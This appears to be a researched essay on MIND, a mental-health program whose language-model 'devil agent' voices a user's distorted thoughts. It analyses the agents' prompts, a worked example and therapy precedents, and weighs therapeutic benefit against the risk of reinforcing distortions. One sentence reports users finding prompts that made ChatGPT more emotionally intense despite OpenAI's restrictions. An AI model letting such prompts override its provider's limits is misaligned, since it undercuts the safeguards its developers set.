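# Language-model agents that voice a user's cognitive distortions: therapeutic purpose and the risk of reinforcement

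## Cognitive distortions and the software that imitates them

Some mental-health software uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to play a character who thinks the way the user does at bad moments. The user has to reply to the character. *MIND* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a lawyer at his desk late at night who dreads losing a case. "If I fail this case, my career is over," he says, and he wonders why he is so useless. The user, who came to the program with a similar worry, acknowledges that the lawyer is under stress and suggests writing the fears down to see how likely each one is.

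This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a person voices the gloomy thought and a therapist, a friend or a chatbot answers it. Knowing what psychologists think is wrong with the lawyer's sentence helps explain why anyone would want to swap the roles, and why others might object.

### Beck's model

A cognitive distortion is a habitual error in interpreting events, usually to one's own disadvantage. The idea is central to cognitive therapy, which the American psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed from work with depressed patients. Cognitive therapy is now part of a wider family of treatments called cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Beck started from the idea that distress comes from how a person interprets an event, not from the event alone. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* gives the invented example of Louie,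 who fails a job interview. Louie already believes that any big setback will spread to every area of life, so he concludes that he is inadequate as a person and that more failure is inevitable. He feels sad, loses energy and stops trying. Another applicant who received the same rejection might assume that somebody else had more experience, and apply elsewhere.

Beck called these quick interpretations automatic thoughts because they arrive without deliberation. Below them he placed rules and assumptions about how life works, and below those, core beliefs, which are old, general and hard to change. *Measuring Cognitive Errors Using the Cognitive Distortions Scale (CDS)* gives an example with all three layers. A man greets a friend, she does not answer, and he thinks "she doesn't care about me". He may also assume that friends stop caring about people who let them down, and beneath that he may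 hold the core belief that he is unlovable.

*Turkish Version of the Cognitive Distortions Questionnaire* describes a cognitive distortion as a process with no content of its own that helps turn events and existing attitudes into negative automatic thoughts. A sentence therefore can't be identified as a distortion from its wording alone. A lawyer who says "My career is over" may be making an error or giving a fair summary, depending on the evidence the lawyer has.

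Beck first listed six types: drawing conclusions without evidence, attending to one detail out of context, overgeneralising, magnifying or minimising, taking things personally, and thinking in absolutes. Later lists are longer and differ from one another. Chen and colleagues give their character ten types to choose from, and other researchers use twelve or eighteen. The types overlap, and the lawyer's sentence would fit several. According to *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service*, they all involve thinking that is unrealistic, exaggerated and too rigid.

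### Catastrophising, emotional reasoning and their near misses

Catastrophising means treating the worst outcome as likely and unbearable. *Understanding Pain Catastrophizing* summarises Beck's version, in which the person believes total disaster is the most probable outcome and does not consider likelier ones. For example, an employee whose manager messages on Thursday evening to ask for a quick word the next day might spend the night working out how to pay the rent without a salary, although most such requests are not about losing a job.

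Now suppose the firm has announced that it will close the branch in March. An employee there who fears losing the job is afraid of something likely, and a therapist would be wrong to try to correct that fear. But the definition has two parts, and the employee can be right that the job will probably go and still be wrong that life afterwards will be unbearable.

Emotional reasoning means taking a feeling as evidence that something is true. The instructions for MIND's character describe it, in Chinese, as roughly "I feel it, so it must be true". A passenger who is terrified during take-off and concludes that the plane is unsafe is reasoning this way. The fear is real, but it would be just as strong on a safe plane.

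Feelings do carry information, however. Someone who is uneasy about a new flatmate may have noticed, without putting it into words, that his stories about his last address do not match, and the unease is then a good reason to ask. Dread every Sunday evening is decent evidence that someone dislikes their job. *Emotional Reasoning Processes and Dysphoric Mood* describes the mistake in emotional reasoning as giving emotional states "disproportionate influence", so that they settle a question about the outside world that evidence should settle. The same study notes that cognitive-behavioural models mostly trace how thoughts influence emotions, and that researchers have done little work on how emotions influence thoughts in clinical disorders.

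Software that works with distortions has to make these distinctions too. *Validating the architecture of cognitive distortions in Russian discourse using artificial intelligence* used language models to label distortions in text and had to instruct them not to count ordinary self-disclosure. "I felt sad when X happened" is a report, whereas "X happened because I am unworthy" is a distortion. The wording is enough to tell these two apart, but it can't show whether a fear of losing a job is justified. A program that starts from one typed sentence about losing a job can't check whether the firm is really closing the branch, so it could treat a justified fear as an error of thought.

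### Answering a thought: cognitive restructuring

Cognitive restructuring is the therapy technique of identifying a distorted thought, testing it against evidence and forming a more accurate one. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (Berwian, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2025) divides it into four steps and works through a case similar to the lawyer's, in which a client has made a mistake at work and is afraid, sad and losing interest in the job.

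1. The client identifies the automatic thought: when my boss learns about this, they will fire me.
2. The client works out how the thought is distorted. Here it treats dismissal as the certain result of one mistake, which is catastrophising.
3. The client challenges it by listing evidence on both sides. A previous boss did punish mistakes. Against that, the current boss has given good feedback, offered a promotion three months ago, did not fire a colleague who reported a mistake, and has said that mistakes will have no personal consequences.
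4. The client rebuts the thought and defends a new one: the boss might ask me to correct the mistake but will not fire me.

Clients often do this on a worksheet with columns for the situation, the thought and the emotion, and rate the emotion again once they have an alternative thought. They also list the evidence for the bad thought in its own column, which distinguishes the technique from cheering oneself up. If they found more evidence for the thought than against it, they would have to conclude that the fear is justified. The therapist mostly asks questions so that clients reach the alternative themselves. The exercise may also reveal a deeper belief, in this case "I am terrible at my job and deserve to be fired", which the therapist may take up later.

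Cognitive therapy has empirical support, but it is less clear how much of the benefit comes from cognitive restructuring. Berwian and colleagues cite an early study of patients with major depression in which adding cognitive therapy to behavioural therapy brought no advantage. They also cite a large recent meta-analysis of internet-delivered CBT for depressive symptoms, in which restructuring had weaker effects than other components. They interpret this to mean that restructuring works for some people and not for others. Software built around restructuring therefore uses a technique whose separate contribution is uncertain even when no software is involved.

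### Language models in a role

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It writes by repeating that prediction, a fragment at a time. A prompt is the text the model receives before it starts writing, and it can include standing instructions that the user never sees. A role-playing agent is a language model instructed to speak as a particular character and stay in that role. The term "agent" usually also implies other components around the model. Chen and colleagues list a profile (the character's background, written into the prompt), a memory of what has happened so far, some means of planning, and the output or action itself.

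In their February 2025 preprint on MIND, Chen and colleagues call the distorted character the devil agent. They begin its prompt by telling the model that it is a patient experiencing cognitive distortion, and forbid it to step out of character.

The lawyer who speaks the line about the lost case is fictional. The model writes despairing sentences because they fit the prompt, and under a different prompt it will write the calm advice that follows. Such characters are therefore easy to produce and to fit to a person's stated worry, but a line can sound exactly right without accurately reflecting how that person thinks.

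### Who is listening

People build simulated distorted thinkers for several purposes, and the risks depend mainly on who hears them.

Trainee therapists are one audience for this software. Medical and counselling schools have long used simulated patients, played by actors or fellow students, so that beginners can practise without hurting anyone. Wang, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *Patient-Ψ*, replaced the actor with a language model. They had interviewed twelve mental-health experts and trainees, and the experts said that their training had not prepared them for real patients and that role-play with classmates was unrealistic. Two clinical psychologists then wrote 106 "cognitive models" of invented patients, drawing on summaries of real therapy transcripts. Each model uses an eight-part diagram from Beck's school: the patient's relevant history, core beliefs, intermediate beliefs and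 coping strategies, then one situation and the automatic thoughts, emotions and behaviour it sets off. Some form of the belief "I am helpless" appears in 94 of the 106.

The model, GPT-4, receives one of these descriptions and one of six conversational styles. The plain style is easier for the trainee than the others, which include a patient who is upset and resistant, one who reveals little, and one who agrees with everything. The trainee talks to the patient, tries to reconstruct the hidden diagram, then compares the attempt with the original.

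Wang and colleagues tested the system with 20 practising professionals and 13 social-work students. The professionals found it more like real patients than GPT-4 given only a general description of a depressed or anxious person, and the students felt that it improved their skill and confidence more than their existing training did. These are perceptions, and the study did not measure whether the students went on to treat anyone better. It also does not show how such a voice affects a person who shares the beliefs it expresses, because a trainee hears "I am helpless" as a clue to somebody else's condition.

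Researchers also test chatbots on simulated patients, which are language models playing the person seeking help. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Psychotherapy* (Na, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, in which a "doctor" chatbot questioned a "patient" chatbot whose prompt stressed symptoms, emotions and resistance. In this setup, the patient chatbot's distorted statements go to another program, and the researcher reads the transcript.

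MIND copies the thoughts of the person it is talking to, and the dispute is about this use. The user states a worry, the program builds a scene around it, and the devil agent speaks as what Chen and colleagues call the user's "alternate self". They hope that a self-critical user will learn some self-compassion by comforting this figure. A more convincing simulated patient gives a trainee better practice, but a more convincing devil agent sounds more like a voice the user may already half believe. Chen and colleagues want this close match, and acknowledge that the devil agent may amplify the distortions that another part of the program then helps the user to challenge.

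### Distress is not the same as reinforcement

Reading one's own worst thought on a screen is likely to be unpleasant, but that alone does not count against the method, since effective therapy is often unpleasant too. In exposure therapy, an established treatment for phobias and other anxiety disorders, a person who dreads speaking in public might begin by meeting two or three friends and work up to giving a talk. Berwian and colleagues explain that the fear has to be present because a person who expects nothing bad to happen learns nothing when nothing bad happens, and one who feels safe only because the therapist is in the room may learn very little. Therapists no longer think the fear must also subside before the session ends, because the evidence did not support that view, so a client can still be shaken after a useful session.

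Reinforcement is a rise in how strongly or how often the user believes a distorted thought. Two users might each begin 70 per cent convinced that one lost case would end their career. One finishes the scene upset, but a week later is only 40 per cent convinced. The other enjoys the scene and finishes in a good mood, but a week later is 85 per cent convinced and has the thought every morning. Only the second user has suffered reinforcement, yet a mood questionnaire at the end of the session would have wrongly identified the first. Detecting reinforcement requires asking about the belief itself, and asking again after some time has passed.

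*Cognitive distortion based explainable depression detection and analysis technologies* describes the common view that distorted thoughts worsen mood and daily functioning, which leads to more negative thoughts. Someone prone to emotional reasoning might take their misery during the scene as further proof that the devil agent was right. The comparison with exposure therapy is only partly reassuring, because a client in that therapy faces the feared situation and finds that the disaster does not happen, whereas a MIND user faces a character who insists that it will.

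Designers of such software expect that users who hear a distorted thought from an outside speaker will find it easier to examine and answer, and will come to believe it less. The contrary view is that hearing their worst thought put fluently and personally, over several rounds, could make the thought more familiar and convincing, especially for users who are already unwell and have no therapist at hand.

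## How an agent is prompted to voice the user's distortions

The devil agent is one of four language-model agents in MIND. The other three write the scene, coach the user and plan the story, and the four differ mainly in their prompts. Chen and colleagues printed these prompts in an appendix when they published the system in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The appendix shows how a one-sentence worry becomes a despairing speech, and how much information about the user the program has when it writes that speech.

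### One round of MIND

The user begins by typing a worry and choosing a theme, such as work, family or money. A round then goes like this:

1. The trigger, the agent that sets the scene, writes up to 200 words of background in which a character with the user's worry gets into difficulty. Its prompt rules out dialogue, descriptions of anyone's psychology and judgements about the characters.
2. The devil reads the scene and writes what the character is thinking.
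3. The guide, in the role of a professional counsellor, reads the scene and the thoughts and advises the user on how to help. It has to follow a specific therapeutic method and should prefer concrete actions to general advice. It must not comfort the character itself.
4. The user reads the scene, the thoughts and the advice, and writes some comforting words.
5. The strategist reads those words and plans the next turn of the plot and any change in the character's thoughts. It also decides whether the story is over.

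The trigger then writes a new scene from the plan, and the next round begins. Chen and colleagues use a letter for each piece of text:

| Symbol | Text | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| W | The worry | The user |
| T | The theme | The user |
| S | The scene | The trigger |
| D | The distorted thoughts | The devil |
| G | The advice | The guide |
| C | The comforting words | The user |
| P | The plan for the next round | The strategist |
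| M | The memory, a running summary of the rounds so far | The guide |

The small number after the letter gives the round, counting from zero. The memory is needed because the full history would soon become too long for a language model to process efficiently. After each round, the model picks out the main events, emotional states and patterns of distortion, merges them with the older summary, and keeps any signs of progress.

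The guide's advice is already on the screen when the user starts to reply, so the user never sees the devil's speech on its own. This may reassure a nervous user, but it also makes the reply hard to interpret, since a sensible answer might come from the user's own thinking or from the guide's suggestions.

After the opening screen, users contribute only the comforting words, and no later step includes a question about their own worry. If someone gave the character good advice while feeling steadily worse, the program would have little information to detect it.

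### What the devil reads

Chen and colleagues summarise the devil's part in two equations, one for the opening round and one for every later round:

D₀ = π_d0(W, S₀)

Dᵢ = π_di(Cᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ), for i > 0

π stands for a language model with a particular prompt, so π_d0 is the devil in the opening round and π_di is the devil in a later round i. Each equation shows which text the model produces from the input texts in brackets. In the opening round, the devil generates the distorted thoughts D₀ from the worry W and the first scene S₀. In a later round, it generates them from the user's comforting words Cᵢ₋₁ and the strategist's plan Pᵢ₋₁, both from the previous round, and the new scene Sᵢ.

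The devil's equation includes the user's worry only in the opening round. The trigger still has the worry in later rounds, so it can reach the devil through the scene. In the printed prompt, however, the devil's template has a space for the scene but none for the worry, even in the opening round. If the template is complete, the devil never receives the user's own sentence, only a story that another agent has made from it. The template for later rounds includes a history of the character's thoughts and the types of distortion the devil chose at the start, neither of which is in the equation.

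The plan P has two parts. The trigger receives the next turn of the plot, and the devil receives a short description of how the character's thoughts have changed. So before the devil replies to the user, the strategist has determined whether the user's words worked.

The paper is inconsistent about which round's memory the strategist receives. In the description of the steps, it gets the previous round's memory, Mᵢ₋₁, but the equation for the plan, Pᵢ = π_s(Mᵢ, Cᵢ), uses the current round's. The strategist's template also has a space for a summary of the story so far. This probably comes from the guide, which has to begin its answer by summarising the scene and the character's thoughts. A mistake in the guide's summary could therefore change the plot.

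### The devil's prompt

The opening prompt gives the model the scene, and the model must return a type of distortion, the patient's thoughts and the reasons for them. The thoughts must be in the first person and sound like speech, with fillers and hesitations. The whole answer can be at most 200 words.

The prompt lists ten distortions, and the model itself chooses among them based on the scene. They are emotional reasoning, overgeneralising, mental filtering (seeing only the negative side), "should" statements, all-or-nothing thinking, mind reading, magnification, personalisation, labelling, and fortune telling, which here means assuming the worst without checking the facts. Catastrophising is not on the list, although Chen and colleagues elsewhere name it as a typical example of what the devil produces, so a catastrophic thought would have to be classed as magnification or fortune telling.

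The prompt then briefly defines five traits that psychologists often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It also has rules for expressing personality in speech. For example, an introverted patient should answer briefly, while an extraverted one may talk for longer.

To stay in its role, the model must not reveal that it is working from background information or add details that the background lacks. Chen and colleagues threaten it with a penalty for breaking these rules, though they describe no way of imposing one.

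Some of these rules would suit a simulated patient for medical students better than a user's "alternate self". For example, the character's grasp of medical terms should match their education, and a character with an open personality should have a positive attitude to treatment, but a story about a failed exam involves no treatment. Chen and colleagues connect the devil with the simulated patient, and they seem to have adapted the devil's prompt from a simulated patient's.

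Near the end there is an order, with an exclamation mark, that the character always exhibits some cognitive distortions.

### Orders to object and orders to improve

From the second round on, the devil responds to the user's words. The prompt for these rounds allows it to accept or reject the user's advice, but states twice that contradiction is more likely. This is probably because a devil that gave in immediately would offer the user little practice.

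The English prompt then requires the character to get better at every step and each round to end with a positive change in its thoughts. The strategist's prompt contains a similar pair of demands. The Chinese prompts in Chen and colleagues' February 2025 preprint do not have this conflict, because they do not require improvement in every round.

| Instruction | Chinese prompts, February 2025 | English prompts, November 2025 |
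|---|---|---|
| Devil, opening round: always show some distortion | Yes | Yes |
| Devil, later rounds: always show some distortion | Yes | No |
| Devil, later rounds: contradiction is more likely | Yes | Yes |
| Devil, later rounds: thoughts improve every round | No | Yes |
| Strategist: the character is likely to resist the advice | Yes | Yes |
| Strategist: thoughts improve every round | No | Yes |

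A good writer could follow both of the English instructions in the devil's prompt, since people often say "that's easy for you to say" and still go away slightly less sure of their position. The strategist's instructions are harder to reconcile. Its prompt requires a positive change, but it also requires the plot and the character's thoughts to stay the same in any round where the user's words have no effect. No output can meet both requirements in such a round. Chen and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the choice of words, so the model could follow one instruction in one session and the other in the next.

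This makes the character's reaction a poor sign of whether the user's answer was good. If the user writes only "cheer up, it'll be fine" and the model follows the instruction to have the character improve, the character feels better anyway, and the user may conclude that "cheer up" is a good answer to a distorted thought. If the user instead asks the right question about the evidence, the character will probably still argue, because contradiction is more likely whatever the user writes.

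In the main text of both versions, Chen and colleagues describe a devil whose distortions gradually weaken as the user comforts it. The English prompts fit that description better than the Chinese ones, which let the devil soften if the strategist's plan calls for it but require some distortion in every speech it makes. A character who reliably gets better may well affect people differently from one who never fully does, so a finding about one devil need not hold for the other.

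### How personal is the copy?

Chen and colleagues included the personality traits to make the devil imitate the user more precisely and personally. But the templates only define the traits, with no space for the user's level of each, and the user's opening input consists of a worry and a theme. The user's education is also missing, though it is supposed to affect the character's vocabulary. The model therefore has to express the user's personality without a description of it, while following a rule against inventing background.

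*PsyPlay* (2025), which gives role-playing agents a personality, describes each character more fully in a role card. One card describes Jennifer, who is 28, "a bit low in extraversion", and has found social situations difficult. Because Jennifer is invented, *PsyPlay* could give her any level of extraversion. To fill in such a card for a real user, MIND would need a questionnaire or a sample of the user's writing.

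The type of distortion is also a guess. Two students might both type that they are afraid of failing an exam, one because she thinks "I'm stupid" and the other because she thinks "my parents will never speak to me again", though she doesn't doubt her ability. Their typed sentences are the same, so the devil might well give the second student a speech about being stupid. She would then be comforting somebody with a different problem and hearing a harsh thought that had not been hers.

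Shirvani (2025), in *Talking to an AI Mirror*, copied users more closely, building "self-clone" chatbots that imitate how a user talks and supports other people. In an experiment with 180 participants, people were more emotionally and intellectually engaged with a self-clone than with a chatbot acting as a generic counsellor. The clone's believability explained part of the difference. The copied voice was supportive and the experiment measured engagement, so the result suggests only that resemblance makes people pay attention. It is still unknown whether they would pay the same attention to a voice that belittles them, which is an important question for MIND.

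*InnerPond* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) left more of the description to the users. Seventeen young adults, each deciding between two careers, described several of their own inner voices with help from a language model. Each voice became a separate agent, shown on screen as a lotus leaf on a pond. The participants could watch the agents talk to each other or mediate between them. The design draws on Dialogical Self Theory, in which the self consists of many positions, such as "I as dreamer" and "I as fearful", that talk to one another.

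In an early version of *InnerPond*, the voices argued in a group chat. Jeon and colleagues dropped the idea because it implied that one voice had to win, and they wanted every voice to get a fair hearing. In MIND, one voice does have to lose, because the devil is instructed to express distorted thoughts. This difference matters when the fear is reasonable. An employee whose branch really is closing could give *InnerPond* a worried voice and treat it as a sensible adviser, but MIND's devil would exaggerate the worry because it is prompted to distort any worry. Jeon and colleagues built *InnerPond* to find out how people experience such conversations and did not test whether it helps them.

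A closer copy may not be better. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 mental-health professionals and 6 prospective users about self-clones, and concludes that a perfect replica is neither feasible nor advisable. One counsellor objected that it would also reproduce the client's insecurities, fears and judgements, which are the parts that the devil's designers want. Several of the professionals saw a use for partial copies of this kind, such as one that speaks as the client's inner critic, but they also thought that a clone too unlike the user would stop being believable.

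They also pointed out that people are unreliable sources about themselves. Clients hold back embarrassing details, and their core beliefs may emerge only over many sessions. Someone may call himself a narcissist because a partner said so in a quarrel, and a program that relied on his description would build the insult into the copy. MIND, which works from a single typed worry, has no protection against this. The interviews dealt with an imagined technology for people with mild symptoms, so they offer informed opinion, not evidence of such a program's effects. Shirvani and colleagues mention one public reaction to a close copy, from the singer Grimes, who described her chatbot's command of her internal monologue as "terrifying".

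### The exam-failure case

Chen and colleagues print one complete four-round example. The user worries that they study hard but still get poor grades, and that effort seems useless in a society that rewards talent. The theme is given as work issues, although the worry is about grades. The same story appears in Chinese in the February preprint, so the English text seems to be a translation. If so, the Chinese prompts probably produced it, and the character's improvement in the later rounds did not depend on an instruction to improve every time.

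In the trigger, a student is alone in a study room at two in the morning, with a red "fail" in her exercise book. Someone has written in a new notebook beside her that heaven rewards hard work. The devil reports three distortions (overgeneralising, all-or-nothing thinking and emotional reasoning) and gives her a speech that begins "I... I'm really useless." She says that she isn't cut out for studying, will certainly fail next time as well, and is a failure.

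This is already much worse than the worry the user typed. The user had complained of poor grades, and the trigger turned them into a fail. The user had also written that effort seems useless, a complaint about how society works, and the devil turned it into a judgment of the student herself. A person who types such a worry may well be thinking something similar, but nothing in the input shows it.

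The guide recommends sympathy first, and then evidence against the student's idea that she is not cut out for studying. Following this advice, the user asks her to remember exams that went well and suggests that her method was at fault. In the second round, the student still feels that the whole world is laughing at her, but she recalls a good result in linear algebra and some correct answers in calculus, and decides to try again. She concedes a lot for a character who is supposed to contradict the user.

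In the third round she takes some of it back. She now thinks that the good result in linear algebra doesn't mean anything and that calculus may be harder this time. She also voices a new fear, "will I really not be able to graduate?" Graduation was not part of the user's worry or the trigger's scene, and the strategist's plan for this round included only a fear of failing again. The devil added it despite the rule against going beyond the background.

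This is convincing characterisation, because anxious thoughts tend to move on to something bigger when somebody answers them. But a user who came with a worry about grades has now also read about not graduating, in the voice of a character meant to resemble them. The guide sensibly suggests asking how likely it is that calculus will be harder and what evidence there is, and then what other ways forward there would be even if she did not graduate. These questions cover both halves of catastrophising, which are how likely the worst outcome is and how bearable it would be.

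By the fourth round the student is calmer. She says that without a diploma "it feels like many doors are closed", decides to focus on the immediate problem, and thanks the user. The guide restates her remark as the belief that all paths are blocked, and calls it all-or-nothing thinking. But many doors do close to people without a diploma, and she had not claimed that all of them would. The strategist then has her realise that it was too extreme to think everything would be ruined if she didn't graduate, which is stronger than anything she said in that round. The guide's third-round summary also quotes her as fearing that she is a bird that can never fly, though she never says this. These slips are small, but they show the agents correcting distortions that another agent introduced.

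Chen and colleagues have a language model play the user in this conversation so that the system can run automatically, without a human. They instruct the model to act as a patient with cognitive distortions, to comfort a character whose thoughts are similar to its own, and to base its words partly on the guide's advice. That is why the replies follow the guide so closely. A tired or irritated person might ignore the advice or agree with the devil.

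In the last round the simulated user says that it, too, often thinks not graduating would be the end of the world. This remark means very little, because the prompt asks the model to play someone who thinks like the character. For the same reason, the example can't support Chen and colleagues' comment that it shows the user growing more self-compassionate and making peace with the worry. If a human user said the same thing, it would be alarming, because it would suggest that the user had adopted a fear the devil invented. Chen and colleagues also tried MIND on a few human volunteers, but this case is not from those sessions.

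The evidence in the conversation is also fictional. The devil supplies the student's result in linear algebra. The simulated user assures the student that she pays attention in class and always hands in her homework, which nobody had mentioned before. Cognitive restructuring depends on real evidence, so a human user would have to apply the guide's questions to their own grades afterwards, and MIND has no step for this.

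### Characters that users set up themselves

Anyone can get a general chatbot to speak harshly in a chosen role by typing a description of the character, without a system like MIND. Shirvani and colleagues report that people have used Replika and Character.ai, two apps for talking to artificial characters, to make versions of themselves or of people they love. They also mention the artist Michelle Huang, who gave her childhood diaries to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to talk with her younger self.

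*Customizing Emotional Support* (Zheng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the chatbots people build. The researchers made a website called ChatLab, where users fill in text boxes about themselves and the chatbot they want, and the site combines the answers into a prompt they can edit. Twenty-two adults from mainland China, all moderately or highly lonely, used it for seven to ten days and created 118 different characters. The researchers screened out people with severe mental-health conditions or a formal diagnosis, although one participant later listed diagnosed depression among his difficulties.

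Most of the characters were predictable, such as pets, friends, philosophers and psychologists. But some participants recreated people who had hurt or upset them. One asked for a cunning, irritable academic adviser who doesn't understand students. Another based a character on a roommate he had quarrelled with and specified that it should be argumentative and disrespectful. A third talked to a simulated version of his former partner about regrets he had never expressed. A fourth, who was nervous of her doctoral supervisor, made a gentle version of him to practise on.

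These stressors are other people, whereas MIND's devil speaks as the user. The two can overlap, because an adviser who calls a student hopeless may be repeating what the student already believes. The characters that participants created to mirror themselves were closer to the devil. One woman asked the chatbot to be her shadow, a figure who believes that silence solves most of life's problems, and told it not to bother with comforting words.

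A young woman whose family had favoured boys wrote a mother character who makes her daughters sacrifice everything for their brother. She then played the brother to find out how it felt to receive that mother's love. This did not work, because the character kept treating her daughters fairly. The woman said the fairness gave her a different kind of comfort by letting her glimpse another sort of family.

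Users who set up such characters have more control than users of MIND. They know the adviser or the roommate, can describe exactly what the person is like, and can rewrite the description mid-conversation. But they have no guide to suggest an answer, and no strategist to steer the story towards recovery unless they write one in.

Some participants in Zheng and colleagues' study complained that the harsh characters' replies were "too neutral and calm", and the student with the irritable adviser thought the chatbot was bad at being nasty. This may be why Chen and colleagues insist so heavily on distortion and contradiction in the devil's prompt. Without such instructions, a model trained to be polite and helpful tends to drift back towards reassurance. Zheng and colleagues also cite an analysis of social media posts in which users had found prompts on their own that made ChatGPT more emotionally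 intense despite OpenAI's restrictions. ChatLab ran on GPT-3 and GPT-4 models, which are now several generations old, and a current model may play an unkind character much more convincingly.

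## The case for letting users answer their own distorted thoughts

Many people who are hard on themselves are kind to others. A student who calls herself stupid after failing an exam would probably not say so to a friend who failed it too. Chen and colleagues want MIND to use that difference. They expect users who are kind to the character to become somewhat kinder to themselves. They think this will especially help people who struggle to feel compassion for themselves through imagination alone, because the program gives them somebody to be kind to.

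MIND takes the idea from virtual-reality exercises in which people comfort a virtual figure and then change places with it to receive comfort themselves. MIND keeps only the first half, so its users see the character feel better but don't hear their own kind words spoken back to them.

Therapists were voicing their patients' worst thoughts long before language models existed, and much of the case for MIND rests on that practice.

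### A friend with the same problem

The closest human precedent is a role-play that David Burns, an American psychiatrist who developed his own version of CBT, describes in the Feeling Good podcast episode *Paradoxical Double Standard Technique* (2018). The therapist plays a dear friend who is almost the patient's identical twin, describes the patient's problem as their own, and asks what the patient thinks. Patients typically answer with great compassion. The therapist then cross-examines them to make sure they believe every word, and asks them to write the answer down for their own use.

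In a clinician's example in *the double standard*, Alice was depressed and called herself "a lazy fuckup" whenever she got stuck on an assignment. The therapist played Gina, a friend with Alice's genes, childhood and present circumstances, and asked Alice whether Gina was a lazy fuckup too.

MIND's opening scene is similar, with a language model playing the therapist. The devil says "I'm useless", never "you're useless", so it doesn't attack the user. Burns considers this form of role-play gentle enough that it would almost never upset a patient, which supports the view that MIND is less harsh than it sounds.

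But he sets conditions. The therapist must first have shown real empathy and dealt with any reasons the patient has for not wanting to change. The patient must also have a double standard, judging himself more harshly than others, so the technique fails with the occasional patient who hates other people as well as himself. MIND checks none of these conditions and leaves out the cross-examination. A user who thinks everyone who fails an exam is stupid would have nothing kind to say to the student except what the guide suggested.

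### Arguing with the negative voice

Externalisation means giving a thought to an outside speaker so that its owner can examine and answer it. Burns's best-known form, the externalisation of voices, is more confrontational than the role-play with a friend. He demonstrated it in Feeling Good (2018) with Sarah, a member of his training group. She had written down her negative thoughts and believed most of them at 70 to 100 per cent. She chose to start with the thought that she would never get back into the shape she had been in three years earlier, and she and Burns identified the distortions in it.

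Burns then played "Negative Sarah" and attacked her with the thought, using "you". She replied as "Positive Sarah", using "I". Both characters had her name, so she was arguing with herself rather than her teacher. They went through her other thoughts in the same way, sometimes swapping roles, until she called each victory "huge". After a few minutes of this, she rated nearly all her negative feelings at zero. The session illustrates the technique well but is poor evidence that it works, because Sarah was a trainee helping her teacher demonstrate his method, and Burns himself asked whether she was just being nice.

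Burns describes two ways a patient can answer a distorted thought in Feeling Good's *Role-Play Techniques (Part 4)*. The patient can argue that the thought is false. He can also agree with it calmly or with humour, which Burns calls the acceptance paradox. For example, a therapist who thinks "I'm not as good as I should be" might agree that he has plenty of flaws and add that he will still be learning at 85.

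Burns usually starts with the friend and moves on to externalisation of voices only when the patient has thoroughly defeated the thought. The next step may be the "feared fantasy", in which the therapist plays a cruel critic who tells the patient to their face what they dread others are thinking. MIND has no such progression, so the devil's first speech is as bleak as the model happens to make it.

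Burns's devil's-advocate technique has a different purpose from the devil agent, though it sounds like a precursor. He uses it for habits, addictions and procrastination, where the thought is tempting rather than painful. In Feeling Good's *Role-Play Techniques (Part 5)*, Sara, a therapist, has been putting off a brochure for her practice. Burns and his co-host play the devil by voicing her own excuses, beginning with "you can do it later", and she has to refuse.

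Judith Beck's textbook *Cognitive Therapy* (1995) describes rational-emotional role-play, an exercise for patients who say they know a belief is wrong but still feel it is true. The patient first argues for the feeling, and the therapist answers with reasons. Then they swap roles, and the therapist repeats the patient's emotional arguments for the patient to answer, now that the patient has heard how the therapist answered them. Both say "I" throughout because both are playing the patient.

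### Chairwork with the self-critic

In chairwork, the patient plays both parts in a dialogue, moving from one chair to another. Therapists adopted it partly because arguing with a thought often isn't enough. *A little less talk, a little more action* (Pugh, 2019) notes that challenging thoughts sometimes brings no lasting change, and proposes chairwork as a possible remedy. *Working with the inner critic in patients with depression using chairwork* (Kroener, Mahler and Sosic-Vasic, 2024) describes patients whose thinking improves while their feelings stay the same, which therapists call a "heart-head" lag.

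Their own sessions, for adults with depression, last about 90 minutes. The therapist first asks whether the patient has any reservations. If so, the reluctant part of the patient, called the "inner protector", gets its own chair, and if it refuses permission, the first session's dialogue is about that refusal. Otherwise, the patient speaks as the critic from one chair and as, for example, the anxious self from the other. The patient then stands beside the therapist, looks at both chairs and comments as a well-meaning companion would. If there is time at the end, the therapist plays the problem and the patient answers with the solution they have just worked out. This last exercise is the most similar to MIND, which starts with it, before the user has worked anything out.

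Shahar (2020), in *New Developments in Emotion-Focused Therapy for Social Anxiety Disorder*, gives a different reason for using chairs. In emotion-focused therapy, the best way to change a painful emotion is to arouse a healthier one, and reasoning comes second. A patient might say from the critic's chair that everyone at a meeting will see how stupid she is. The therapist wants her to reply from the other chair with anger at being spoken to like that, or with compassion for the person who has to listen to it. According to *Effectiveness of Emotion‐Focused Therapy for Self‐Criticism*, a 2026 meta-analysis, therapists encourage these responses by having clients feel the effect of the criticism and say what the criticised self needs, such as acceptance or support. This is probably the best argument for why MIND asks users to offer comfort as well as evidence.

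*Experiential therapies including Chairwork*, a 2026 review, describes how a harsh critic may become compassionate by the end of the dialogue. The patient speaks the critic's words in chairwork, so a gentler critic means that the patient has found something gentler to say. MIND's devil also softens, but a language model writes that change.

### When the patient loses

Sometimes the negative voice wins, and the therapist's response depends on the technique. In the externalisation of voices, the therapist asks who won. If the patient did not win convincingly, they swap roles and the therapist demonstrates a stronger answer. Burns thinks people almost never get a huge win on their first attempt.

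With a habit, Burns does the opposite. When Sara's first reply to the devil was half-hearted, he gave her no tips and suggested that she might not want to work on procrastination at the moment. She became agitated, insisted that she did, and answered convincingly on her next attempt.

In chairwork, a weak answer is normal at first. Shahar expects patients to respond to the critic with helplessness or despair, and the therapist works from that response over several sessions. *Characteristics of vocal cues, facial action units, and emotions* describes a short laboratory version in which each person had three minutes to speak as their own critic and three to reply. Even in this version, researchers asked questions to help participants who got stuck.

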